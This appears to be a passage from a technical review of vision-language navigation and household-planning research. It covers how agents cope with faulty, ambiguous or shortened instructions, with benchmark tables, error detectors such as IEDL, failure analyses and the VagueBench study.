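Older agents relied little on the landmarks named in their instructions. Zhu and colleagues left the instructions unchanged and painted over the mentioned objects in the camera images. Success fell by 5 to 24%, depending on the agent, but painting over the same number of random objects did nearly as much harm, so hiding the mentioned objects accounted for only 2 to 5 percentage points of the drop. An agent that used landmarks to decide when to turn should have done far worse.

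*Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) describes a newer agent that tracks which parts of the instruction it has carried out. When researchers forced it to make wrong moves, it went back to the right place and continued from there. It relied partly on landmarks. Without them, the gap between its scores for finished and unfinished parts shrank by 29% at the boundary between them. However, the instructions in this test were correct, so the agent only had to notice its own mistakes. Going back and following the same instructions again will not help if the speaker made the mistake.

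### Comparing the instruction with the walk

Taioli and colleagues left BEVBert unchanged and trained a separate program, the Instruction Error Detector & Localizer (IEDL), to look for contradictions after each walk. IEDL uses a transformer to compare the instruction with an encoded panorama from each place the agent chose to visit. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the instruction contains an error, and the position of the word most likely to be wrong.

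They measure detection by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faulty instructions that the detector catches against the share of correct ones that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty instruction higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

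For comparison, they also tried a simple landmark check. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to list the rooms and objects in the agent's views, and flags the instruction if it names something not on the list.

| Error in the instruction | AUC of the detector | AUC of the landmark check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Object | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Room | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Room and object | 0.91 | 0.64 |
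| Direction, room and object | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The detector is barely better than guessing at finding wrong directions, although these do the most damage of any single error. Taioli and colleagues point out that when the wrong turn comes near the end, the agent has already seen most of the landmarks, so checking landmarks doesn't reveal the error. BEVBert also reached the goal in nearly half of the episodes with a wrong direction word, and in those episodes it probably passed everything the instruction mentioned.

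The training may also be partly responsible. The detector learned from instructions that contained all three errors at once, so it could do well by spotting wrong rooms and objects without learning to check turns. Its score of 0.94 on instructions with all three errors does not show that it checks turns, because it scores 0.91 when only the room and object are wrong.

The detector also located errors imprecisely. Its predictions were on average 7.7 words away from the wrong word, compared with 11.3 for random guesses. In an instruction of about 32 words, a miss of that size often lands in the neighbouring clause.

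Taioli and colleagues then ran the detector on the original R2R-CE instructions, with the alarm threshold at 0.99. It flagged 25 of the 1,839 episodes in the unseen validation split, and a manual check confirmed that 8 had wrong annotations. On RxR-CE, the free-movement version of RxR, it flagged 118 of 3,669 episodes, of which 10 had a real fault, such as a wrong direction, a misplaced goal or a defect in the building scan. The detector had not been trained on RxR-CE and worked with a different agent there.

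Eight bad episodes are too few to change the rankings on R2R-CE, but the true number is probably higher, because the researchers inspected only the flagged episodes. A detector with an AUC of 0.58 for directions will miss most instructions that confuse left and right. False alarms would also be a nuisance on a working robot. Even at this strict threshold, about two in three alarms were false on R2R-CE and more than nine in ten on RxR-CE.

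### Asking about a suspect word

*I2EDL* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) runs the same detector during the walk, from the agent's fourth step onwards, so that an error can be corrected before the walk ends. If the error score reaches 0.6, the agent quotes part of the instruction and asks whether a particular word in it is wrong. If that word is within one word of the actual error, a simulated user supplies the correct word. Otherwise, the agent continues with the unchanged instruction.

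Constant questions would annoy a real user, so the researchers introduced a measure called success weighted by interaction number (SIN):

$$\text{SIN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\, q_i / \max(1, e_i)}$$

S has the same meaning as in SPL, q is the number of questions in the episode, e is the number of errors in the instruction, and λ sets the penalty for asking. With their choice of λ = 0.01, a successful episode with one error and four questions counts as 1/(1 + 0.04) = 0.96 of a success, so the penalty is mild. They also report the mean number of questions per episode.

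The table compares I2EDL with an agent that never asks, an agent that asks about a random word at every step from the fourth onwards, and an agent that has the correct instruction from the start. Half of the episodes in each set contain errors. Success rates are in per cent.

| | Never asks | I2EDL | Always asks | Correct from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, direction errors | 53.4 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
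| SR, all three errors | 52.4 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 61.9 |
| SR, average of five sets | 55.4 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 |
| SIN, average of five sets | 55.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 | – |
| Questions per episode | 0 | 0.90 | 3.70 | – |

I2EDL has the best success weighted by interaction number (SIN), but it recovers only 0.7 of the 4.7 points that correct instructions would have gained. It recovers nothing for direction errors, and an agent that asks about random words does better.

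The timing of the questions explains some of this. The agent that always asks poses 3.7 questions per episode, so a typical walk lasts about seven steps and the first question comes roughly halfway through. By then, an early wrong turn has already taken the agent off course. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers started the agent with the faulty instruction and gave it the complete correct one after a set number of steps. The later the correction came, the fewer episodes succeeded, and the decline was steepest for direction errors and for all three errors combined.

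If the agent asks sooner, a landmark it has not yet seen may just be further along the route. The detector learned from complete walks, and a lamp still unseen at the end of a walk is a better sign of a mistake than one unseen at step four. The simulated user is also more helpful than many people would be. Someone who misremembers the study as being on the left will probably insist on it when the agent asks.

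### Agents built on large vision-language models

The agents in these experiments are small by current standards. Their successors use language models with billions of parameters, which might fill gaps in instructions and notice contradictions more easily.

Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, replaced mainly unimportant words, such as "the" or minor adjectives, with blanks in RxR instructions. With half of these words blank, success fell by 12% for NaVid and 21% for Uni-NaVid, both built on large models, and by 28% for ETPNav, an older map-building agent. Since the blanks were meant to spare the landmarks and turns, these drops confirm that unfamiliar text is a problem in itself.

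Deleting words from an instruction does not always affect an agent's decisions. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), researchers removed one, three or five words at a time from the instructions for 100 navigation decisions. The deletions had no measurable effect in 32% of cases for an agent called CorrectNav, and in even more cases for AwareVLN. In about half of the cases where a deletion did matter, the most influential words came from outside the part of the instruction that people considered relevant.

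Peng and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent of the direction swap. They selected 82 R2R-CE episodes that begin with a clear turn and also have walkable floor on the opposite side, then reversed only that first direction word. An agent counts as following the word if it veers at least 30 degrees to the named side within the first 5 metres. Results are in per cent.

| Agent | Follows original word | Follows reversed word | SR, original | SR, reversed |
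|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwareVLN | 91.5 | 43.9 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Peng and colleagues' agent | 82.9 | 70.7 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| CA-Nav | 64.6 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 17.1 |

CA-Nav went to the same side about two thirds of the time whichever direction word it received, so the word had no visible effect. AwareVLN responded to the word, but in 55% of the reversed episodes it still turned in the direction given in the original instruction. It may have detected the next landmark on that side or taken the more obvious route. Peng and colleagues' agent followed the wrong word most often, and its success rate halved.

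Disobeying the instruction improves the success rate here because the goal has not moved. An agent that recognises the mistake scores the same as one that ignores direction words altogether. The difference matters when a correct instruction leads away from the obvious route.

Rewording landmarks can lower an agent's success rate even when the new wording is correct. Peng and colleagues also rewrote 200 instructions in four styles without changing their meaning. AwareVLN's success rate fell from 59% to 50% when the rewrite described the landmarks in other words, but was 61 to 63% with the terse, colloquial and neutral versions.

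In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) object that a swapped word in R2RIE-CE may describe a route that does not exist. The dataset also has no correct path for the altered instruction, so a change in the agent's behaviour does not prove that it followed the new word. They therefore spliced together parts of existing instructions to create pairs in which both instructions are valid. The two instructions describe the same walk up to a fork, then different branches. They placed agents at 3,252 of these forks, with the same views and history for both instructions, and recorded the next four actions. The correct actions always differ within those four, so an agent that acts the same way both times must be wrong for at least one of the instructions.

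Uni-NaVid, which had the highest published success rate on RxR-CE of the four agents tested (56.1%), produced identical actions at 86% of the forks. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4%, did so at 32%, and the other two agents did so at 25 to 31%. StreamVLN produced identical actions least often when the choice was between left and right (27%), compared with 37% when it was between going forward and turning left.

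Four actions cover only a short distance, and some of the spliced instructions may read awkwardly, so part of this insensitivity may come from the test. But those limits apply to all four agents, and Uni-NaVid is still far less sensitive than the others. At most of these forks, changing "left" to "right" or omitting the word would probably not immediately change where Uni-NaVid goes.

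## Ambiguous instructions in the standard benchmark and their share of failures

The experiments so far damaged instructions on purpose, but the original R2R-CE instructions have gaps too. The people who wrote them had already seen the route, and Taioli and colleagues found that a few of the instructions are wrong. The more failures these flaws cause, the more a success rate of 60% reflects the quality of the instructions rather than the agent's ability.

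### Which way to go and where to stop

*What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. An instruction has directional ambiguity if it fits more than one path at some point along the way, and docking ambiguity if it fits more than one stopping place. For example, "turn at the end of the hall" has directional ambiguity if the hall ends in a T-junction, and "stop by the chairs" has docking ambiguity in a room with two groups of chairs.

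To find out whether agents fail more often on such instructions, they ran StreamVLN, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on R2R-CE's unseen validation split and drew 100 successful and 100 failed episodes at random. They then gave three general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) each instruction with ten images spaced evenly along the correct route, and asked for a yes or no on whether each kind of ambiguity was present. Because the images came from the correct route, they did not show where StreamVLN had gone wrong.

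The published score is 100 minus the percentage of episodes with the ambiguity. For directional ambiguity, failed episodes scored 51.7 and successful ones 77.3, so the judges found it in 48.3% of the failures and 22.7% of the successes. Docking ambiguity was 17.7 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. Both gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance in samples of this size.

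### How often an ambiguous instruction fails

The figure of 48.3% is not the chance that an ambiguous instruction leads to failure. That chance also depends on how common failure is, and half of the sample consists of failures by design. On the full split, StreamVLN succeeds in 56.9% of episodes and fails in 43.1%. Wang and colleagues do not take this step, but Bayes' rule combines their figures as follows:

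$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{ambiguous}) = \frac{0.483 \times 0.431}{0.483 \times 0.431 + 0.227 \times 0.569} \approx 0.62$$

The same calculation for 1,000 typical episodes gives these numbers:

| Judges' verdict on direction | Failures | Successes | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 208 | 129 | 337 | 62% |
| Clear | 223 | 440 | 663 | 34% |
| All | 431 | 569 | 1,000 | 43% |

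About a third of the instructions are directionally ambiguous by this standard, and navigation fails nearly twice as often on them as on the clear ones. The measured failure rate on ambiguous instructions is 62%, but with only 200 judged episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 71%.

More than half of StreamVLN's failures happen with clear instructions. Many of the 208 failures with ambiguous instructions would probably have happened anyway, since StreamVLN fails a third of the time even when the direction is clear. At that rate, there would be 113 failures with ambiguous instructions, 95 fewer. Even if directional ambiguity caused that entire difference, it would account for only 22% of all failures, and without those failures the success rate would rise from 57% to about 66%.

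Docking ambiguity probably makes less difference. If the judges found it in 30 to 50% of the successes, a gap of 17.7 points means it raises the failure rate by about 18 points, compared with 28 points for directional ambiguity. The two increases can't be added, because an instruction may have both kinds of ambiguity.

### Reasons to doubt the causal reading

Wang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity "directly increases the likelihood of navigation failure". Their data show only that the two go together.

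Longer routes could lead to both more ambiguity labels and more failures. Judges who see ten images of an average R2R-CE path get one view every five or six actions. On a path twice as long, they miss twice as much between images, and may call an instruction ambiguous because they lack the image that would make it clear. Longer paths also give the agent more chances to go wrong. Buildings full of similar rooms could have the same effect, since they make instructions harder to write and routes harder to follow.

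The images can also make an ambiguous instruction look clear. They show the correct route, so they may not include a second doorway, behind the camera or around a corner, that also fits the instruction. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human judges, so it is hard to tell which error is more common.

R2R has three instructions for each path, which makes it possible to compare ambiguous and clear instructions for the same route. If StreamVLN failed more often with the ambiguous instruction, neither the path's length nor the building could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues drew their episodes at random and did not make this comparison. The experiments that delete words from an instruction are better evidence that missing words cause failures, but they can't show how often the original instructions lack something important.

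### A red dot at the goal

Wang and colleagues' remedy is StereoNav, an agent that receives the goal's position along with the instruction. A program draws a red dot on the camera image where the goal lies. If the goal is out of view, the program puts the dot at the left or right edge to show which way to turn. It places the dot using the positions of the camera and the goal, so the dot shows the straight-line direction to the goal, even through a wall.

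On a subset of R2R-CE, a simple one-camera version of the agent succeeded in 34.4% of episodes without the dot and 52.3% with it. The complete agent, which has two cameras and learns to estimate depth, reached 72.8% on the unseen validation split, or 81.1% with additional training data.

The dot supplies the goal's position, so in the house with three upstairs bedrooms, the agent no longer has to work out which one the speaker meant. StereoNav is therefore useful when someone knows that position. Wang and colleagues list its scores in the same table as those of agents that receive only words, but the two sets of scores are not comparable.

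The gain of 17.9 points does not measure the harm done by ambiguity either, because the dot also helps an agent that has a clear instruction but cannot follow it, such as one that fails to recognise the staircase. Even with the dot on the screen, the simple version failed in nearly half of its episodes, so it must have had problems other than not knowing where the goal was.

Outside the simulator, the user has to supply the target position. In trials on a humanoid robot, a language model extracted it from the user's command, such as one to stop next to another robot "about 7 meters ahead and 1 meter to the left". StereoNav succeeded in 60.6% of these trials and StreamVLN in 24.3%. But people rarely give directions in metres, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that StereoNav cannot yet handle commands without this information.

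### When the dot is in the wrong place

People often misjudge distances by a metre or two. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues moved the dot to a random point within 1, 2 or 3 metres of the goal. The table gives the results for the complete agent without additional training data.

| Largest possible shift | Average shift | SR | OSR | SPL | Navigation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 72.8% | 76.6% | 56.4% | 3.0 m |
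| 1 m | 0.7 m | 70.3% | 74.7% | 50.7% | 3.2 m |
| 2 m | 1.4 m | 65.4% | 72.4% | 42.2% | 4.0 m |
| 3 m | 2.0 m | 50.6% | 71.5% | 33.0% | 4.9 m |

With the largest shift, StereoNav still comes within 3 metres of the goal in 71.5% of episodes, only 5 points below its rate with the correct dot, but its success rate falls by 22 points. It reaches the right area and then stops somewhere else in about 21% of episodes, up from 4%.

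Part of the reason is geometric. From 10 metres away, moving the dot 2 metres sideways changes its direction by only 11 degrees, so the agent still heads for the right part of the building. From 2 metres away, the same shift changes the direction by 45 degrees.

The unchanged instruction still describes the stopping place, so an agent that recognised the place from the description could ignore a dot 2 metres to one side. StereoNav evidently relies on the dot to decide where to stop. An agent that stopped exactly on the dot would still be within 3 metres of the goal in a straight line, so most of the new failures must come from episodes where StereoNav stops some way beyond the dot, or where the dot has landed behind a wall or a piece of furniture. The successful walks also become less direct, with SPL divided by SR falling from 0.77 to 0.65.

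This matters for docking ambiguity in general. An agent that knows roughly where the goal is can get close, but for the last few metres it needs either the exact position or the ability to match the description to the room. When StereoNav is given a correct dot marking the goal, 93.9% of its successful episodes end within half a metre of the goal. For StreamVLN, which has only the words of the instruction, the figure is 36.4%.

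### How far agents get with the same instructions

If 34% of the instructions really forced a choice between two equally good routes, even an agent that followed every clear instruction perfectly would have to guess on the rest. It would succeed in about 83% of episodes, which is the 66% with clear instructions plus half of the other 34%. No agent could be expected to do better, so we can check this limit against current success rates.

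The official R2R-CE test server closed in January 2026, according to *PoseVLN* (2026), so researchers now compare agents on the unseen validation split. PoseVLN reaches 64.6%. Two other models trained for navigation, MELIOR-N (*X-Nav Technical Report*, 2026) and the model in *Robostral Navigate* (2026), score higher. The results for general-purpose models come from the 100-episode sample that Zhou and colleagues used. One person also attempted those episodes with the same camera view and controls as the models.

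| Agent | Episodes | SR |
|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | Full split | 56.9% |
| PoseVLN | Full split | 64.6% |
| MELIOR-N | Full split | 70.5% |
| Robostral Navigate | Full split | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 82.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with mapping tools | 100 | 88.0% |
| Human tester | 100 | 94% |

Another team, in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), measured 80% for GPT-6 Astra on a 100-episode subset, and 88% in an extended evaluation.

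The human tester and the best agent both exceed 83%. The agent improved from 82.3% to 88.0% through tools that build a map and suggest places to walk to, without any change to the instructions' wording. Many of the instructions that the judges called ambiguous must therefore either be resolvable by looking around or not be ambiguous at all. Some may also fit two stopping places so close together that both count as correct.

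This comparison is rough because the human result comes from one person on 100 episodes, and Zhou and colleagues cannot rule out that the commercial models were trained on the benchmark. But the person failed only six times, which suggests that few of the instructions were impossible to follow.

### The 18 failures of a strong agent

Even the best agents fail in more than one episode in ten. Failures caused by the instructions should be easier to see in an agent that makes few simple mistakes. The most detailed record of such an agent's failures comes from a run of Claude Opus 5.5 without mapping tools, which failed 18 times. Zhou and colleagues sort these failures into four groups, none of which is unclear wording.

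| Main cause | Failures | Typical distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or wrong branch | 7 | 10.1 m |
| Wrong decision about where to stop | 5 | 3.6 m |
| Search that went too far | 4 | 16.3 m |
| Obstacle or defect in the scan | 2 | 7.9 m |

The first two groups closely resemble directional and docking ambiguity, but Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the agent. Their main diagnosis, covering the first and third groups, is that the agent commits to the most obvious match and never undoes the choice. In 14 of the 18 episodes, the correct alternative was visible in the images the agent had received. The agent turned back in only three, each time too late.

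One instruction mentioned "the leftmost door". The agent had looked around and its images showed an open doorway on another wall, but it went through the open door in the middle of its first view and ended 26.6 metres from the goal. This looks like a genuine mistake, because "leftmost" should at least have prompted the agent to compare the doors.

Having the right option in view does not always prove that the agent was at fault. A person who sees two matching doors can also be looking at the right one without knowing which the speaker meant. To blame the agent, we have to show that the instruction, together with what the agent could see or go and look at, favoured one door over the other.

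Repeated runs do not settle this either. Nine of the 18 episodes failed in all three runs of the model, and the other nine succeeded at least once. An occasional success might mean that the instruction was sufficient and the agent sometimes failed to follow it, or that the instruction was ambiguous and the agent sometimes guessed right, as it would about half the time when choosing between two doors.

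In all five stopping failures, the agent narrowly missed the 3-metre limit, ending between 3 and 4 metres from the goal. In one, it stopped about a metre and a half short of a bar counter and missed the limit by 3 centimetres. "Stop at the bar" does not specify how close to stand, so this counted as a failure only because of the 3-metre limit.

The failures in the last group came from the simulation, not from the agent's reasoning or the wording of the instructions. In one episode, the left-hand doors were solid glass in the building scan and a sofa blocked the right-hand ones. In the other, the agent could not get past the threshold of an open doorway, although the software reported every step as carried out. A few benchmark episodes may be impossible for similar reasons. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) reports 99 English episodes in RxR-CE, or 2.7%,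 with goals that its agent cannot reach in the simulated building.

Weaker agents' failures show more clearly that an agent can confuse similar-looking options even when the instruction distinguishes them. In *NavJev* (2026), the agent failed 73 of 100 R2R-CE episodes, 60 of them because it chose the wrong place to walk to next. In the published examples, the correct and incorrect directions look much alike. The paper suggests that the right choice may depend on phrases such as "the second hallway to the left". That phrase is enough to identify the correct direction if the agent can count hallways.

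### Sorting failures without reading the instruction

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-LaViRA*, automated the sorting for a larger number of failures. They pooled 1,800 trials of one agent on six benchmarks, including R2R-CE, RxR-CE, object searches and drone flights. They classified the 697 failures with fixed rules based on the agent's final distance from the goal, the length of its path and whether it had ever come close enough to the goal.

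The largest group, with 319 failures, is "early stop on wrong target". In these trials, the agent stopped after about 12 metres, on average 11 metres from the goal. In another 172, it reached the goal area but kept moving. Only 22 fall under "wandered and lost", the failure a bystander would be most likely to notice. The rest are 48 stops slightly short of the goal and 136 wrong answers in a question-answering task.

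On R2R-CE, the agent comes within 3 metres of the goal in 73.7% of trials but succeeds in 60.7%, so in 13% it reaches the goal and fails to stop there. In another 26%, it stops early at the wrong target. These two errors account for almost all of its failures.

Ding and colleagues suggest that in the early stops the agent misread the instruction, fixed on the wrong landmark or trusted a faulty detection. Their rules for grouping episodes cannot confirm this because they do not use the instruction. If an instruction fits two lounges and the agent stops in the wrong one, the rules group that episode with those in which the agent misread a clear instruction.

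The other Uni-LaViRA experiments are better evidence that the agent causes some of the failures. Uni-LaViRA keeps a checklist of the steps in the instruction, and it can return to an earlier place and choose again after looking at images of its failed attempt. It succeeded in 60.7% of R2R-CE episodes with both features and 49.0% with neither. The instructions were the same, so the gain of about 12 points came from the changes to the agent. Ambiguous wording could still have contributed to the failures that these features prevented, because an agent that can go back can try one of two matching doors and reject it if the next landmark does not appear.

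To find the causes of failures, Chen and colleagues' method, CanTest, treats an agent as four parts: perception, memory, planning and decision. After a failed episode, it replaces one part's output at one step with the correct output and reruns the rest of the episode. If the agent then succeeds, that error helped cause the failure, and CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest such error. In tests on three agents, these corrections repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures, depending on the agent and the part.

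This is stronger evidence than sorting by distance because it shows that changing one output changes the result. But CanTest can attribute failures only to the agent. A language model writes the test instructions, and its prompt requires them to be "minimally ambiguous", so the wording is meant to be clear.

The method would give misleading results on ordinary instructions. Suppose a speaker says "go through the door" in a room with two doors, and the agent picks the wrong one. An expert program that has the building's map and knows the goal then supplies a plan that leads through the right door. With this plan the agent succeeds, and CanTest reports a planning error, although no planner could have told from the words which door was meant. StereoNav's red dot has the same limitation when used for diagnosis. An agent's success once it has the answer doesn't show whether the instruction lacked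 the necessary information or the agent failed to use it.

### When both the agent and the instruction are at fault

In *When Agents Get Lost*, Shami, Abedini and colleagues allow for both causes. They examined 492 failures of GROKE, an agent that uses a language model to follow walking directions through city streets. GROKE has no camera and reads a text description of a map. A walk counts as a failure if it ends more than 25 metres from the destination. Three of the researchers studied the agent's reasoning and path in these failures and could assign more than one cause to each.

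Limitations of the agent contributed to 74.2% of the failures, errors in carrying out actions to 46.5%, problems with the language to 23.2% and difficult street layouts to 12.4%. Half of the failures had more than one of these types of cause, so a failure that involves a language problem often involves a mistake by the agent as well.

Underspecified instructions make up only 24.6% of the language problems, or about 28 failures, which is less than 6% of the total. Including instructions with unclear directions or vague distances raises that share to at most 12%. In the most common language problem, with 48 cases, the instruction mentions something that is not on the map, such as the colour of a building. Many of those details would help an agent with a camera.

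These shares are much lower than the 48.3% of StreamVLN's failures in which Wang and colleagues' judges found directional ambiguity. Part of the difference comes from the setting, since street directions with named landmarks leave different gaps from indoor ones. The teams also counted different things. Wang and colleagues' judges counted an instruction as ambiguous whether or not the ambiguity affected the agent, while Shami and colleagues looked for what went wrong in each walk. If an instruction was vague but the agent had already taken a wrong turn for another reason, the first method counts an ambiguity and the second may not. The estimate that directional ambiguity causes at most 22% of StreamVLN's failures is closer to Shami and colleagues' results than the 48.3% is.

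The analyses agree more on where agents fail than on why. Deciding where to stop is a major problem in every failure count that records it. Stopping errors account for 5 of Claude Opus 5.5's 18 failures, a third of Uni-LaViRA's failures on R2R-CE and 37% of GROKE's failures, although the definitions of these errors differ.

One of Claude Opus 5.5's failures would be classified differently under different methods. The agent followed a red carpet through six rooms and stopped at a fire extinguisher 34 metres from the goal. It had passed within 3 metres of the goal near the beginning, and it wrote along the way that it might have gone too far. Zhou and colleagues classify this as a search that went too far. Under Ding and colleagues' rules, the agent reached the goal and failed to stop. CanTest would probably classify it as a planning error, because a correct plan at the right moment would have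 ended the walk earlier. Shami and colleagues' scheme would allow both a stopping error and an underspecified landmark. Judges who saw only images of the correct route might well call the instruction clear, because the second extinguisher, where the agent stopped, was nowhere near that route.

The agent was partly at fault in this case because it did not look around the early rooms and did not act on its uncertainty. But it could stop at the wrong extinguisher only because the building had more than one, and the instruction's writer, who was looking at the correct route, had no reason to mention the other.

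## Instructions that people find sufficient and agents do not

People can fill in many of the details that an instruction leaves out. Someone who hears "heat the bread" in a kitchen with a microwave will use the microwave. In 2026, two teams built benchmarks to test whether agents can fill in such details too. One team shortened household instructions by removing details that reviewers considered redundant. The other gave agents a need without naming the object that would meet it.

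### Shortening household instructions

*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu et al., 2026) pairs 1,303 instructions with shorter versions. The originals come from ALFRED, an older dataset of household tasks such as washing a vegetable and putting it on the counter. About half of the tasks take place in kitchens and the rest in living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

Qu and colleagues used the test framework from *EmbodiedBench* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in which a model receives a camera image and writes a plan using ready-made commands such as "find an apple", "pick up", "open" and "turn on". The simulator carries out each command, including the walk to the apple, and reports if a command is impossible. Because the simulator handles navigation, agents fail mostly by choosing the wrong objects or actions.

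The shortening takes four forms. The first pair of instructions in the table is invented and the others come from Qu and colleagues.

| Type | What goes | Full version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity abstraction | An object's features or number | "Put the two red apples on the table." | "Put the apples on the table." |
| Procedural compression | How to do something, or where to fetch an object | "Heat up the bread with the microwave." | "Heat the bread." |
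| Constraint relaxation | Part of the exact placement | "Place the cup on the counter next to the microwave." | "Place the cup next to the microwave." |
| Prior knowledge reduction | What common sense or earlier events would supply | "Pick up the knife, cut the bread." | "Cut the bread." |

A shortened instruction in VagueBench can lose several kinds of detail at once. Three reviewers independently compared each shortened instruction with its longer version, and the pair stayed in the benchmark only if all three agreed that both versions had the same purpose and that the shorter one was unambiguous in that room. The reviewers did not have to carry out the task. Feng and colleagues had people walk their shortened routes, but VagueBench has no human success rate to support the reviewers' judgment.

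### Lower success and more empty plans

Qu and colleagues tested four models and two ways of organising a model's work. In ProgPrompt, the model writes its plan as a program, and in ReAct, it alternates between reasoning and acting. Results are in per cent.

| Agent | Success, full | Success, short | Empty plans, full | Empty plans, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 39.5 | 10.3 | 18.9 |
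| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5 | 28.4 | 10.7 | 18.0 |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8 | 35.2 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4 | 29.9 | 15.4 | 21.6 |
| ReAct | 31.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every agent did worse with the short versions. GPT-4o's score fell 9.60 points from 49.12%, and the average relative drop was 19.65%. These models are one or two generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

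In the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models lost more. Success fell from 26.2% to 23.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version and from 43.5% to 28.4% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Qu and colleagues conclude that scale makes models more dependent on extra detail. They also cite a 3-billion-parameter version that barely declined, but it succeeded in under 2% of tasks to begin with, so it could not have fallen far. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-VL-72B is as large as the worst-affected model and lost only 5.5 points.

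Empty plans, which contain no commands, rose by an average of 54.10% in relative terms. Their average rate went from about 12% to 18%, a rise of 5.5 points. A robot that does nothing when asked has failed visibly, so missing information does not always lead to a confident error. For GPT-4o, empty plans rose by 8.6 points while success fell by 9.6, so most of its lost successes may have become empty plans. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the extra empty plans could account for at most half of the drop in success.

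Some empty plans are harder to notice. Yang and colleagues explain that a model produces one when it wrongly treats the task as complete. If a robot has washed the cabbage but not yet put it on the counter, an empty plan makes it stand still, exactly as it would after finishing. The simulator can detect this error because it ends the episode automatically once the goal is met, but a kitchen has no such check. Yang and colleagues also examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures on household tasks and found that in 13% the model had stopped too early because it treated the task as complete. Qu and colleagues do not report when in the task the empty plans occurred, so the share that a bystander would notice is unknown.

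ReAct never produced an empty plan, but its share of invalid actions rose from 39% to 49% with the short instructions. The simulator rejects such actions, so the software at least has a record that something went wrong.

### Whether the missing details were redundant

Qu and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the agents, arguing that the short instructions lacked nothing essential. Some of their examples support this. When they shortened "Wash the cabbage in the sink" to "Wash the cabbage", the agent went for the faucet instead of the sink, though few people would need to be told to use the sink.

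Success also fell, from 40.9% to 25.9%, in pairs where annotators replaced an action with an equivalent one, even though this replacement removes no information. Some of these pairs had lost other details as well, so the replacement may not explain the whole drop. But if the change of wording alone caused much of it, wording probably contributes to the drops from other kinds of shortening too.

The placement instructions are less convincing. "Next to the microwave" also allows a shelf or a table, but the original instruction required the counter. Qu and colleagues write that relaxing a constraint enlarges the set of possible solutions. The framework measures success by comparing the final state of the room with a formal description of the goal. If that description still requires the counter, an agent that puts the cup on a shelf beside the microwave fails even though it followed the short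 instruction.

"Put the cup back" has a similar problem. An agent that took the cup out of the fridge can work out where it belongs, but one that finds it on a table cannot.

Entity abstraction reduced success by 48% in relative terms, constraint relaxation by 47%, prior knowledge reduction by 41% and procedural compression by 30%. All four exceed the 19.65% average, so they probably describe Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the agent with the largest drop. Within procedural compression, leaving out where to fetch an object reduced success the least, by 23%. The "find" command leads the agent to the object, which may be why the agent often didn't need this detail. In *REI-Bench*, a test of household planning from longer dialogues, planners likewise had more trouble when speakers referred to objects indirectly than when part of the context was missing.

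Success declined more as instructions lost more kinds of detail, by 12% with one kind missing and by 40% with four or more. Qu and colleagues suggest that agents can compensate for one missing clue but not for several. The reviewers' mistakes could also produce this pattern, because each additional cut is another chance to remove something necessary.

### The earphone trial

Qu and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs outside the simulator by giving full and short versions of an instruction to a small robot arm with a camera and Qwen2.5-VL-72B as its planner. The full version was to put "the two earphones from red and blue cubes" on the table, and the short one mentioned only "the earphones". The arm succeeded in five of ten trials with the full version and in one of ten with the short one.

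The short version omits the number of earphones and their location. Neither detail is needed if the only earphones in view are on the red and blue cubes, but if there is a third earphone nearby, a person would not know whether to move it. Qu and colleagues maintain that the task stayed well defined, but they also blame the failures partly on similar-looking objects, which mentioning the red and blue cubes would help to rule out.

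Ten trials per version are too few to establish much. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five against one would still occur about one time in seven.

A second robot test used 27 pairs of full and shortened instructions, three for each subtype of shortening, with five runs per instruction. The robot succeeded in 105 of 135 runs (77.78%) with the full instructions and 62 of 135 (45.93%) with the shortened ones. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the five runs of each instruction are not independent tests. The extra runs also do not show whether the shortened instructions were clear.

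Qu and colleagues argue that physical robots amplify the effect, since the same model lost only 15 points in simulation. But it also started from a much lower score there. Relative to its starting score, it lost 41% on the robot and 35% in the simulator, a modest difference for two quite different sets of tasks.

### A prompt that recovers about half of the loss

To address this, Qu and colleagues added a prompt called the Context Suppression Constraint. In it, they instruct the model to focus on the target object and its final state, not to infer attributes or constraints that the instruction leaves out, and to ignore extra details unless the task requires them.

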